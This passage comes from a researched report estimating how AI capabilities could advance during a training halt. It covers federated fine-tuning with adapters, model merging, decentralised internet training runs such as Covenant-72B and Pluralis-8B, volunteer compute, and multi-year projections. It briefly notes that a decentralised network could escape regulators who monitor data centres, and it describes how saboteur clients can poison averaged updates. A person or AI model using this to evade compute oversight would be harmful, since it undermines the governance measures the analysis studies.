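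Google found that, under good conditions, adding noise need not make a model much less useful. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues measure privacy with a number ρ, where lower means stricter. After pretraining on public text, an American English model with ρ = 1.31 was almost as useful as its predecessor, which was trained without noise. In June 2023 Google launched a successor that combined noise with secure aggregation and reached ρ = 0.25 with the same usefulness. A federation of ten hospitals couldn't expect to keep as much usefulness at the same level of privacy, because it would have far fewer participants to spread the noise among.

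### A few clients can spoil the average

Plain averaging includes every client's update without checking it, so a single saboteur can reverse the result. Suppose 99 of 100 equally weighted clients report that a parameter should rise by 0.01, and one reports that it should fall by 1.99. The average is a fall of 0.01. If clients are weighted by the number of examples they report, a saboteur could also gain influence by claiming to have far more data than anyone else.

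The size limit used for privacy also reduces the damage a saboteur can do. If no update may exceed 0.01, the same saboteur only reduces the average rise from 0.01 to 0.0098. But the limit doesn't stop someone who controls many clients, and secure aggregation prevents the server from inspecting suspicious updates individually. Gboard checks that requests come from genuine devices, which makes it harder to join with a network of fake ones. A volunteer project during a halt might have no trusted way to check this.

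### Why language models need adapters

Language models are so large that uploading all their weights makes every round slow. At 60 megabits per second, a home connection takes about 36 minutes to upload an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight, and about 11 seconds to upload an adapter of 40 million parameters. Over 15 rounds, the uploads take almost nine hours for the full model and less than three minutes for the adapter.

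Smaller updates can reduce accuracy somewhat. *Federated Customization of Large Models* (Ye, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with an image model in which adapters cut communication from 2.56 GB to 7 MB, while accuracy on a test with 100 kinds of object fell from 92.1% to 88.1%. Yang and colleagues argue that federated LoRA tends to perform worse than full fine-tuning, especially when clients' data differ.

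Ye and colleagues consider federated learning unsuitable for training a large model from scratch because individual clients lack enough varied data and each would need a complete copy of the model. During a halt, federated learning would therefore mainly be a way to adapt existing models.

### Averaging adapters gives the wrong product

Averaging LoRA adapters can erase a change that every client learned, a problem that averaging full weights doesn't have. An adapter changes the model by the product B × A, but the simplest federated method averages the B matrices and the A matrices separately. Suppose there are two clients whose matrices are single numbers, and one has B = A = 1 while the other has B = A = −1. Both products are 1, so the clients have learned the same change. But the average B and the average A are both 0, so the combined adapter changes nothing.

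In general, the error is the average of (Bᵢ − B̄) × (Aᵢ − Ā), where B̄ and Ā are the averages over all clients. It is small when the clients' adapters stay close together, as they usually do if every client starts each round from the same adapter. If two clients start at B = A = 1, and one ends with both values at 1.1 and the other with both at 0.9, the average of their products is 1.01, while the product of their averages is 1.00. The error is larger when clients have different data or train locally for a long time.

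Researchers have found several ways to reduce or remove it:

- **Freeze A.** If all clients share the same A and train only B, averaging B gives the exact average product. Clients also send less, but the adapter can't learn as much.
- **Change the frozen matrix.** Yang and colleagues replace A with random matrices that the server and clients generate from shared seeds. Clients switch between them during training, so the combined update can go in more directions than one fixed A allows.
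- **Stack the adapters.** Putting the matrices side by side preserves the sum of the products exactly, but ten adapters of rank 16 become one of rank 160.
- **Keep the strongest components.** The server averages the full products, breaks the result into components by singular value decomposition, and keeps only the strongest. This restores a small adapter but loses some information.

*A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (Franklin, 2026) compared these trade-offs on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Franklin's method trains both matrices at first and freezes A once progress slows. It cut communication by 40.5% compared with sending both matrices throughout, and raised the loss on unseen instructions by only 0.006. Freezing A from the start cut communication by 61.9%, but raised the loss by another 0.018. Plain averaging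 did as well as a version of stacking, so the error in the product hardly mattered in this setting.

### Clients that can't train the same adapter

A phone may only have room for a rank-1 adapter, while a workstation may have room for rank 16. In *Heterogeneous Federated Fine-Tuning with Parallel One-Rank Adaptation*, Zhang, Hu and Xu (2026) divide a large adapter into rank-1 pieces. Each client trains as many randomly chosen pieces as it can and leaves the others fixed in the model. The server then averages each piece over the clients that trained it.

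The test used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and written instructions for 613 tasks. The score, Rouge-L, measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. In the "differing data" column, each client had examples of only 20 tasks.

| Method | Similar data | Differing data |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| Plain averaging, all clients at rank 16 | 66.9 | 61.3 |
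| Mixed ranks, one-rank pieces | 65.0 | 60.8 |
| Mixed ranks, strongest components | 59.1 | 53.5 |
| Mixed ranks, small adapters padded with zeros | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed ranks, stacking | 33.8 | 33.8 |

Plain averaging scored 5.6 points lower when clients' data differed, a loss of about a sixth of the gain from training. The method using one-rank pieces lost little, even though many clients trained much smaller adapters. The large overall gain partly reflects the metric, since a model can raise its Rouge-L score by learning the expected form of an answer.

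With stacking, the model scored exactly the same as the untuned model in every run, so it apparently learned nothing. Zhang, Hu and Xu attribute this to the random adapters that clients start from in every round of this method. Other researchers have had good results with stacking, so the failure probably has more to do with this set-up than with the method in general.

Split fine-tuning is an option for devices that can't hold even a compressed model. The device runs only the first layers and sends their outputs to a server, which runs the rest. In *Just Talk Once*, Geng, Chen and Luo (2026) developed a version in which the device uploads once and can then go offline while the server continues training. It needs a powerful server, so it suits the data-centre case better.

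It also has a privacy problem with open-weight models. To hide the words the model should predict, the device sends their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model. In their own test on a small Llama model, Geng and colleagues recovered the right token from its embedding more than 99% of the time. They assume the server doesn't have the embedding table, but anyone can download the table of an open-weight model.

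### Federated against centralised training

In *Beyond Parameter Aggregation*, Abourayya, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026) compared federated methods with ordinary LoRA training on pooled data. They also proposed that clients send answers instead of weights. Each client answers the same public prompts, and the server groups the answers by meaning and picks a typical one from the largest group. All clients then fine-tune on the chosen answers and their private data.

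The table shows some of their results for an older Llama model with 7 billion parameters and Llama 2 with 13 billion. IFEval measures instruction following, and MMLU measures academic knowledge. The last column gives the total data sent in the 7-billion-parameter run.

| Method | 7B, IFEval | 13B, IFEval | 13B, MMLU | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised LoRA | 54.2 | 58.7 | 43.3 | None |
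| Plain averaging | 50.4 | 52.4 | 43.3 | 3.13 GB |
| Strongest components | 52.6 | 57.2 | 44.3 | 3.75 GB |
| Stacking | 53.3 | 58.5 | 44.6 | 20.63 GB |
| Shared answers | 54.4 | 58.0 | 45.0 | 0.006 GB |

Plain averaging scored four to six points below centralised training on instructions, while the better methods came within about two points. Some of them beat centralised training on MMLU. Training on pooled data should normally be at least as good, so this is more likely due to chance or less suitable settings for centralised training than to federation improving knowledge. The comparison leaves out the untuned models, so it doesn't show how much any method improved them.

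Sharing answers has practical advantages in a halt. The amount of data exchanged doesn't depend on the size of the model, and people can cooperate even if they use different models. But the public prompts in the main tests came from the same datasets as the private examples. Results got worse when Abourayya and colleagues replaced those public prompts with ones in a very different chat format. If most clients make the same mistake, the rest will learn it.

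Other comparisons suggest that federated training can nearly match centralised training. Ye and colleagues report this for prefix-tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and trains a few vectors that steer it. Gboard's federated next-word model did better than its centralised counterpart, plausibly because users' phones held more relevant text.

### How much the models improved

Matching centralised fine-tuning is useful only if that fine-tuning improves the model. Franklin also trained Llama 3.2 3B, using 3,000 examples of general instructions divided among ten simulated clients. He ran 15 rounds with each of three federated methods and repeated every run three times.

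| Test | Base model | Range of federated averages |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, academic subjects | 54.4% | 55.7–55.8% |
| ARC-Easy, school science | 83.2% | 83.6–83.9% |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 70.6% | 73.6–73.9% |
| HellaSwag, likely continuations | 54.0% | 53.5–53.9% |

The three methods were indistinguishable, with averages at most half a point apart. Their scores stayed close to the base model's on every test except BoolQ, where they rose by about three points. Each test had only 500 questions, so a single score has a standard error of around two points, and the results are weak evidence of general improvement.

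TinyLlama shows how a model can learn its training task without becoming more capable. Its perplexity on unseen instructions from the same collection improved from 6.9 to between 3.8 and 3.9, but its score fell by six to seven points on BoolQ and by two to three points on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag. Franklin suspects the original model had scored well on BoolQ partly by favouring "yes", the more common answer.

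Training on a narrow field gave clearer gains. Zhang, Hu and Xu trained Llama 3.1 8B on financial text with plain averaging. Scores rose from 50.6 to 63.5 on one financial test and from 49.9 to 64.1 on another, but fell from 29.3 to 28.9 on a third. They report the untuned model's average as 40.1, but its three scores average 43.3, so their best method improved the average by 10 points instead of 13.

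All of this fits the evidence that ordinary fine-tuning mostly improves the skills shown in its examples. Federation changes whose examples the model can learn from, without increasing how much it learns from each one.

### When local training is better

Federated learning helps when many people need a model to learn the same skill and each has too few examples to train it alone. People who want different things from a model would do better to train their own. If half the users of a writing assistant like short answers and half like long ones, a model averaged across all of them will suit neither group.

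McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images, and averaged their weights. The combined network had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. However, both had learned the same task, and recognising digits is far simpler than writing text. The results for language models above compare federated methods with each other, with centralised training or with the untuned model, so they don't measure how much a client gains by joining instead of training alone.

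A client can also combine the two approaches by training the shared adapter further on its own data. Franklin describes another option, in which clients share only A, on the theory that it holds general knowledge, and each device keeps a personal B. Personal adaptation might be one of the more useful results of federation, because a model adapted to its user's vocabulary and habits can be more helpful without being more capable in general.

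### Merging separately trained specialists

Federated clients combine their models after every round. Model merging combines finished models once, with no further training. Suppose one person has fine-tuned a base model W₀ for programming and another has fine-tuned the same model for medicine. The simplest merge adds part of each change to the original weights:

merged weights = W₀ + a × (W₁ − W₀) + b × (W₂ − W₀)

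When a and b are both 0.5, this is the plain average of the two specialists. Merging takes almost no computation and needs no training data, so volunteers could merge published models on ordinary computers. Adapters can be merged exactly, as in stacking, so two rank-16 adapters become one of rank 32.

A merged model can lose one or both skills even when the changes are added correctly. If training on programming raised a weight by 0.4 and training on medicine lowered it by 0.4, an equal merge cancels both changes. Even without such conflicts, a plain average applies each change at half strength. Whoever merges the models has to test different values of a and b on both fields.

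The specialists must also start from the same model. When McMahan and colleagues averaged their two digit-recognition networks, the result worked only if both had started training from the same random weights. Different networks can store the same skill in different places, so averaging them mixes unrelated parts. People could therefore merge two versions of the same Llama model, but not a Llama model with a Qwen model.

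The digit networks shared a task, so this experiment doesn't show how well merging combines different skills. Merging is more attractive than switching between separate adapters when one task needs several skills at once, but even a good merge would mostly combine abilities the specialist models already had.

### What federation would add in a halt

Federated learning is worth the added complexity only when the data can't be moved. Franklin's 3,000 examples came to at most 11.5 million tokens over all 15 rounds. By the 6-FLOP rule, one consumer graphics card could do that training in a little over an hour. If the owners had been free to share their examples, they would not have needed secure aggregation, noise or protection against dropouts.

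Private data could become more valuable if pretraining stopped. Geng and colleagues cite projections that developers will exhaust public datasets between 2026 and 2032. Medical records, company documents and everyday messages include subjects and ways of writing that public text covers poorly. People also keep producing them, while a frozen model's knowledge gets older.

Federated retrieval lets a model use organisations' documents without being trained on them. It may often be a better choice than fine-tuning, which teaches facts poorly. In one system that Ye and colleagues describe, each organisation searches its own documents and sends the relevant passages to a coordinator, which ranks them and gives them to the model. Because the passages leave the organisation, the system processes them on protected hardware. A hospital can add a new treatment guideline this way without training anything.

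In the data-centre case, a company with a large network of devices could run federated training much as Google does, and use its servers for whatever the devices can't handle. In the commodity case, groups of volunteers or institutions could share adapters for models that each of them can hold, but federated averaging alone wouldn't let them pool their machines to train a larger model than that.

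There is little evidence so far that federation would raise general capability in either case. A group of hospitals might build a model much better at reading clinical notes than anything public, but it would probably solve mathematics problems about as well as its base model.

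## Training one model on many machines over the internet

Unlike federated learning, which pools private data, decentralised training pools computing power. The training text can all be public, so an organiser can divide it into even, well-mixed portions and doesn't need secure aggregation or added noise to protect anyone's messages. The main difficulty is speed, because home connections carry roughly a thousandth as much data per second as the links inside a data centre.

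### How connection speed limits the model

Machines in a data centre often share the work through data parallelism. Each machine holds a copy of the model and computes gradients on its own part of a batch. The machines exchange gradients before every step, so all copies stay identical.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) shows why this fails at home, where a typical connection uploads 60 megabits per second. Each gradient takes 32 bits and has to travel twice, once out and once back in combined form. In ten minutes, the connection can therefore handle

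60,000,000 × 600 / (2 × 32) ≈ 560 million parameters

which Epoch AI rounds up to 600 million. For DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, one exchange would take about eight days. Its training needed about 235,000 updates, so the run would last some 5,000 years.

### Synchronising rarely

DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, lets machines work alone for long periods:

1. All machines start with the same weights.
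2. Each machine takes many ordinary training steps, called inner steps, on its own text.
3. Each machine subtracts its new weights from the old ones.
4. The machines average these differences, use the average for a single outer step, and continue from the result.

DiLoCo differs from federated averaging by adding momentum to the outer step, which applies the average and also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. With 500 inner steps per round, machines communicate one five-hundredth as often as they would if they synchronized after every step. In the original tests, performance fell only slightly.

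The loss grows with the number of copies. According to Epoch AI, going from one copy to eight reduces performance as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 copies would need about six times (1.5^4.4) as much compute as centralised training. Epoch AI calls this a naive estimate, and it extrapolates a very long way from a result for eight copies.

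Later versions also reduce the waiting. Streaming DiLoCo sends part of the weights while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a version in which groups of chips don't wait for each other. Google used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model in data centres across four American regions. The links between them ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, at least 30 times as fast as a home upload. Test accuracy averaged 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. In simulations with frequent hardware failures, the system spent 88% of its time on useful training, and the conventional method spent 27%.

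### Sending smaller updates

Machines can also send smaller updates. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) found no noticeable harm from sending updates at 16 bits instead of 32. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, used 8 bits and synchronised every 100 steps, which together cut traffic 400-fold.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) also left out most of the values. Its method, SparseLoCo, divides the update into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each of these takes 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The machine saves what it didn't send and adds 95% of it to the next update, so a small change that keeps pointing in the same direction builds up until it is large enough to send.

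Each round reportedly took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, with participants limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. These figures are inconsistent, because one compressed update to a 72-billion-parameter model is about 2 GB, which takes 143 seconds to upload at that speed. Downloading the updates of 19 other participants would take another ten minutes. The reported time would be more plausible if the limits were in megabytes per second, which would make the connections eight times as fast. On home connections, participants would probably spend far more of each round waiting.

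### Splitting the model

With these methods, every participant still needs enough memory for the whole model. Pipeline parallelism avoids this by giving each machine only a few consecutive layers, called a stage. A machine receives activations from the previous stage, runs its own layers and passes on the result. The last stage calculates the loss, and gradients pass back through the stages in reverse order. In *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) instead divide a mixture-of-experts model by its experts, so each machine trains only some of them.

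Pipelines produce a lot of traffic. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which each token passes between stages as a list of 5,120 numbers. A text of 4,096 tokens comes to 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second.

Their company, Pluralis, cut the data sent between machines a hundredfold by restricting the model. It chose about 51 directions in advance and built the layers so that everything they add to a token's list of numbers is a combination of those directions. A machine then sends about 51 numbers per token, and the next machine rebuilds the full list exactly. Similarly, two numbers can locate a point in three-dimensional space if the plane it lies on is already known. The restricted model has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, while an unrestricted one of the same shape would have about 12 billion.

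Larger models suit pipelines better. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the traffic but quadruples the arithmetic, so machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

Several machines hold copies of each stage, so that training can continue when one leaves. The copies' weights drift apart, so the machines average a different 5% of the weights every 20 steps, covering all of them in 400 steps. Training continues during the exchange. To keep the progress made in that time, each machine updates its current value by adding the average minus the value it sent. If it sent 0.50, has since reached 0.52, and receives an average of 0.46, its new value is 0.48.

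### Reinforcement learning over slow connections

Reinforcement learning suits slow networks better than pretraining does, because much of the work is writing answers. A machine that only writes answers needs the model's weights, but it computes no gradients and sends back only text. At 17 bits per token, an answer of 20,000 tokens takes about 43 kilobytes.

The new weights still have to reach every machine. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, machines keep generating text with weights that are often two to five steps old while newer ones download. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used this method in 2025 to post-train the existing QwQ-32B into a reasoning model called INTELLECT-2. Epoch AI reports that more than 800 machines took part.

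The trainers discarded groups of answers that all earned the same reward, since the model can't learn from them. This meant even more answers had to be written. The machines that wrote them used four times as much compute as those that updated the weights, so loosely connected machines could do about 80% of the work. But Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting, so the method is probably more useful to people without a cluster.

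Adapters would make this approach practical on commodity hardware. At 4 bits, a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 17 GB and fits on a gaming graphics card. Downloading all its weights again at 16 bits would take 2.4 hours at 60 megabits per second, but downloading a new adapter would take seconds. One well-equipped workstation could train the adapter while hundreds of home computers generated answers to problems with checkable solutions.

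### What the largest runs produced

The runs with the best published results used data-centre cards. The compute figures for Covenant-72B and Node0 come from the 6-FLOP rule.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Data-centre cards: up to 112 H100s |
| Node0 (2025) | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | More than 1,700 consumer-grade cards over the run |
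| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Data-centre cards: about 17 participants at a time, each expected to have at least eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² FLOP | Mixed: mostly consumer and workstation cards |

INTELLECT-1 was trained on machines from 30 independent providers across three continents. The machines worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then took one to seven minutes to synchronise. They spent 96% of the time computing when all were in the United States, and 83% when spread across continents.

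Lidin and colleagues tested several decentralised models alongside centrally trained ones. ARC-Challenge is a harder test than ARC-Easy. Guessing would score about 25% on MMLU.

| Base model | Where trained | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 10B | Internet | 44.8% | 70.3% | 32.7% |
| Consilience, 40B | Internet | 31.1% | 63.7% | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 56.8% | 80.6% | 67.1% |
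| Llama 2 7B | Data centre | 45.1% | 76.2% | 41.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | Data centre | 57.4% | 84.3% | 65.6% |
| K2, 65B | Data centre | 53.8% | 82.9% | 65.5% |

Covenant-72B roughly matches Llama 2 70B with a little over half the training compute. But public training text has improved since Llama 2 came out in 2023, which could hide a loss in performance from decentralisation. Part of Covenant-72B's MMLU score may also come from the end of training, when the developers switched to 14 billion tokens of selected text, more than a quarter of it instructions. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports a score of 61% for an earlier version of the model.

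After fine-tuning, Covenant-72B scored 64% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 79% for the chat version of K2. On the harder MATH problems, it scored 26% to K2's 19%. Training over the internet can produce a usable large model, but Covenant-72B is far from the 2026 frontier.

Other projects have tested larger models but have not yet shown that volunteers could train one. *DiLoCoX* (2025) trained a 107-billion-parameter model for only 4,000 steps, using data-centre cards on an artificially slowed network. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* reports distributed pretraining at the hundred-billion-parameter scale, but leaves mixed hardware, open participation and consumer machines for later stages.

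### How much consumer cards contributed

Pluralis-8B comes closest to training on commodity hardware. Between 14 May and 23 June 2026, 330 outside machines took part, with about 60 connected at a time. Of these machines, 55% used gaming cards (the RTX 4090 and 5090), 23% used workstation cards, and 22% used the L40S, a data-centre card.

Many of these were probably not home computers. Half had more than about 500 GB of main memory, far more than a gaming PC needs, and the median download speed was 703 megabits per second. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes the contributors to its runs as a mix of people at home, cloud servers and small operators who rent out graphics cards.

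Pluralis also did much of the work itself. It ran the first and last stages alone and supplied four machines for each of the five stages between them. Its dashboard showed that it provided 92% of the pooled compute when the run opened to the public. Outsiders' share grew later, but if the company's machines were all equally powerful, it still provided about 56% in the run's stable phase.

The network processed 4.2 tokens per trillion operations of theoretical capacity, 63% of the efficiency of an H100 cluster. Over 40 days, it did as much computing as about 22 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. A single consumer card would have needed about 20 years.

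Avraham and colleagues judge the result by training loss, which ended at 2.41. They also followed a centralised run for 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, and its loss stayed slightly lower. That run used the same restricted layers and partial averaging, so the comparison shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but not how much the compression reduced the model's quality.

In September 2026, Pluralis trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 62 billion tokens to test a redesigned system. The run used about a sixth of the compute of the run before it.

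### Catching up with a frontier that stands still

In December 2025 Epoch AI put the largest decentralised pretraining runs about 1,000 times below frontier runs such as Grok 4's. Decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs grew fivefold a year. If both trends continued, catching up would take about five and a half years. In a halt the frontier would not move, so the time would fall to

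ln 1,000 / ln 20 ≈ 2.3 years

This assumes that the growth lasts and that the halt permits such runs. A full halt would forbid them, because a network that reached frontier scale would be pretraining a new frontier base model. Regulators who rely on monitoring large data centres could miss such a network.

The gap is also wider for commodity hardware, because the runs closest to the frontier used data-centre cards. Grok 4 used about 16,000 times as much compute as Pluralis-8B, so closing the gap at the same growth rate would take 3.2 years. If decentralised training needs six times as much compute for equal quality, it would take another seven months.

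There is no strong reason to expect 20-fold growth to last. The first decentralised runs were tiny, so their developers could scale them up cheaply. If 20-fold growth continued, the largest run would reach roughly 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026, but Covenant-72B is still within the range Epoch AI gave for 2025.

### Recruiting and powering the machines

Epoch AI uses Folding@home, a project in which people lend their computers to simulate proteins, to estimate how large a volunteer training network could be. Folding@home performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. A training network of that speed could complete a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, similar in scale to GPT-4's training. Matching Grok 4's training compute in the same time would take a network 25 times as fast.

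Even 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is optimistic, because it assumes the peak lasts for 100 days. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) puts the peak at only 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and describes it as temporary, with normal capacity much lower. Long's company, Pluralis, promotes decentralised training, so he had no reason to understate the figure.

The number of cards is less of a problem. Matching Folding@home's peak would take about 49,000 good consumer cards at the 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second assumed earlier, and the rental network Salad already has more than that active every day. A run as large as Grok 4's would need 1.2 million cards for 100 days, or seven million with the sixfold penalty.

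If each machine draws half a kilowatt and electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, running it for 100 days would cost its owner $240. The bill for 49,000 machines would be about $12 million, which a sponsor could pay. For seven million machines it would be about $1.7 billion, excluding hardware. Long argues that scattered machines save on cooling and can use cheap surplus power, but he concedes that small devices may do less computing per watt.

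Payment could attract more machines than goodwill does. Covenant-72B rewarded participants through a blockchain, and on average 24 were active at a time. Bitcoin is the most encouraging precedent, with about $30 billion of equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the same money would buy a data centre big enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But Bitcoin machines don't do floating-point arithmetic, so they can't train a model and people would have to buy new ones. Bitcoin also pays participants in something they can sell at once.

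A model brings in little money if anyone can download it. Pluralis wants to split models among participants so that no one ever holds all the weights, which would let them share the profits. This would give people a reason to join, but it would also keep outsiders from freely adapting the model.

So far, interest has exceeded the available places, though on a small scale. During the Pluralis-8B run, requests to join came from 612 different internet addresses, and 208 of these got in. The run was usually full, since the company admitted only about 60 outside machines at a time.

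### Keeping a large network working

Training on small networks already works well when machines come and go. During the training of Pluralis-8B, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps. In tests with a model of about one billion parameters, training degraded only when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed the averaging, and it recovered once the failing machines were gone.

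A network of 49,000 machines would be about 800 times as large as the outside group in the Pluralis run. Folding@home is a poor guide to whether this would work, because its volunteers' computers can run separate simulations, while machines training one model have to keep exchanging results. After outsiders joined the Pluralis run, the directory that machines use to find each other took nine to ten times as long to respond, though response times later settled.

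Distance matters too, because it adds network delay. Contributors with the longest delays completed about 40% fewer batches than those with the shortest, partly because they also tended to have slower graphics cards. Bandwidth above the required 200 megabits per second made no difference. Many home users couldn't meet the requirements, which also included 24 GB of graphics memory and 80 GB of main memory.

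An open network also attracts cheats, especially if it pays participants. In Covenant-72B, a validator measured the loss on a small sample of text before and after applying a participant's update. It also checked that the update helped more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text, to catch people who copied someone else's work. The system then scaled down unusually large updates. Pluralis instead checked that each machine was running unmodified software before admitting it. Both methods need a trusted organiser, and neither run shows how well they would withstand a determined attack.

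### Spending the compute on existing models

A volunteer network could do more with an existing model. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 4% of the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4, or four times an allowance of one hundredth of that compute. If the weights of such a model were open, a network the size of Folding@home could in principle give it a very large amount of post-training.

Far smaller networks would be enough to fine-tune existing open-weight models. One hundredth of Kimi K2.5's training compute is only about twice what the Pluralis-8B run used. Using the full 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take more than three times the compute of Kimi's original training, which would amount to pretraining a new base model.

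Fitting the model onto the machines is the harder problem. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo work if each participant can hold the whole model, so owners of gaming cards could use them for models of up to perhaps 40 billion parameters, mostly by training adapters. Larger models must be split across machines in a pipeline, but Pluralis' hundredfold compression works only for a model designed for it from the start. With an existing model, the machines would have to send the full activations or round them and accept some loss.

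Fine-tuning might still be practical. A trillion-parameter model takes 540 GB at 4 bits, so holding it would take a chain of at least 17 gaming cards, and more in practice. If each token is again a list of 5,120 numbers and 8 bits per number are enough, a text of 4,096 tokens comes to 168 megabits. A machine in the middle of the chain has to upload that much twice, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass. At 60 megabits per second, the two uploads take 5.6 seconds, which would limit the chain to about 730 tokens per second, or 100 million tokens in a day and a half.

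The chain would stop whenever one machine dropped out, so the group would need a spare for every stage. Even so, a few dozen enthusiasts could adapt a model too large for any one of their machines. Reaching one hundredth of the original pretraining compute would take many such chains working together for weeks or months.

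## How far capabilities would rise over one, two and five years

Hardly anyone has published a forecast of how far existing models would improve during a long halt. A rough projection is possible because the gains from post-training and better use can be measured against the normal growth of training compute and efficiency. The projection rests on untested assumptions, so it is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for its exact numbers.

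### Converting gains into years

Suppose a technique has a compute-equivalent gain of G, and effective compute normally grows g-fold a year. The technique is then worth

years of normal progress = ln G / ln g

| Gain | Compute grows 5-fold a year, methods stand still | Efficiency also triples (15-fold in total) | Efficiency grows tenfold instead (50-fold in total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 years | 0.3 years | 0.2 years |
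| 5 | 1.0 years | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |
| 10 | 1.4 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| 20 | 1.9 years | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |

Several of the cheap techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed in 2023 improved models as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, which equals 1 to 1.9 years of growth in compute alone. Without a halt, developers would also have found better training methods, so the 15-fold column is the fairer comparison. By that measure, the same gains are worth only 0.6 to 1.1 years. Each gain counts only once, and a 2026 model already includes part of it.

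### A projection for the two cases

Suppose that adapting and using existing models better is worth a G-fold increase in effective compute in the first year. Suppose also that each later year brings a fixed fraction r of the previous year's progress. After n years the total, in years of normal progress, is

(ln G / ln 15) × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

| Case | First-year gain G | Fraction r | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
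|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 15 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Data centres, low | 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Data centres, central | 4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Data centres, high | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Commodity, low | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Commodity, central | 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Commodity, high | 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

The central data-centre estimate starts at half the normal pace, close to the share of past progress, measured on Ho and colleagues' scale, that came from better methods. Half may be too high, because most of those methods needed a new base model. It could also be too low, because developers could move their pretraining clusters to reinforcement learning, which past estimates of efficiency exclude.

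The commodity estimates are lower because large-scale reinforcement learning is out of reach, and they are measured from a weaker starting point. If the best model for a single gaming card is a year behind the closed frontier when the halt begins, then under the central estimate it would still be about five months behind that halt-date frontier five years later.

A team allowed to spend one hundredth of a model's original training compute each year falls between the two cases. With a first-year gain of 3 and r at 0.6, it would make 0.4 years of normal progress in the first year and a total of 0.9 years of normal progress over five years.

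These estimates depend as much on the assumed baseline rate of progress as on the gains from adaptation. If efficiency would otherwise have grown tenfold a year, the central data-centre total after five years falls from 1.4 to 1.0 years of progress. A slower baseline raises the total. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecasts that compute growth will soon slow even without a halt, because investors want to see returns before committing more money and bigger projects take longer to finish. If compute and efficiency each only doubled every year, five years of adaptation would be worth 2.8 years of progress at that rate.

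### Why the yearly gains should shrink

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a reason to expect r to be well below 1. They describe the growth of efficiency A over time t by a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that developers spend on experiments, and λ sets how much research speeds up as E grows. β is positive and sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Rapid growth in E has so far made up for the increasing difficulty.

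If nobody expanded the clusters, E would stay roughly constant. With β set to 1 for illustration, efficiency would then rise by the same amount each year instead of by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency has grown about 3.5-fold a year. Starting from that pace, it would reach 2.3 times its original level after one year, 3.5 times after two and 7.3 times after five, compared with 525 times after five years of uninterrupted growth. The sevenfold gain equals about 0.7 years of normal progress, between the low and central estimates for data centres, assuming old base models could use every new idea.

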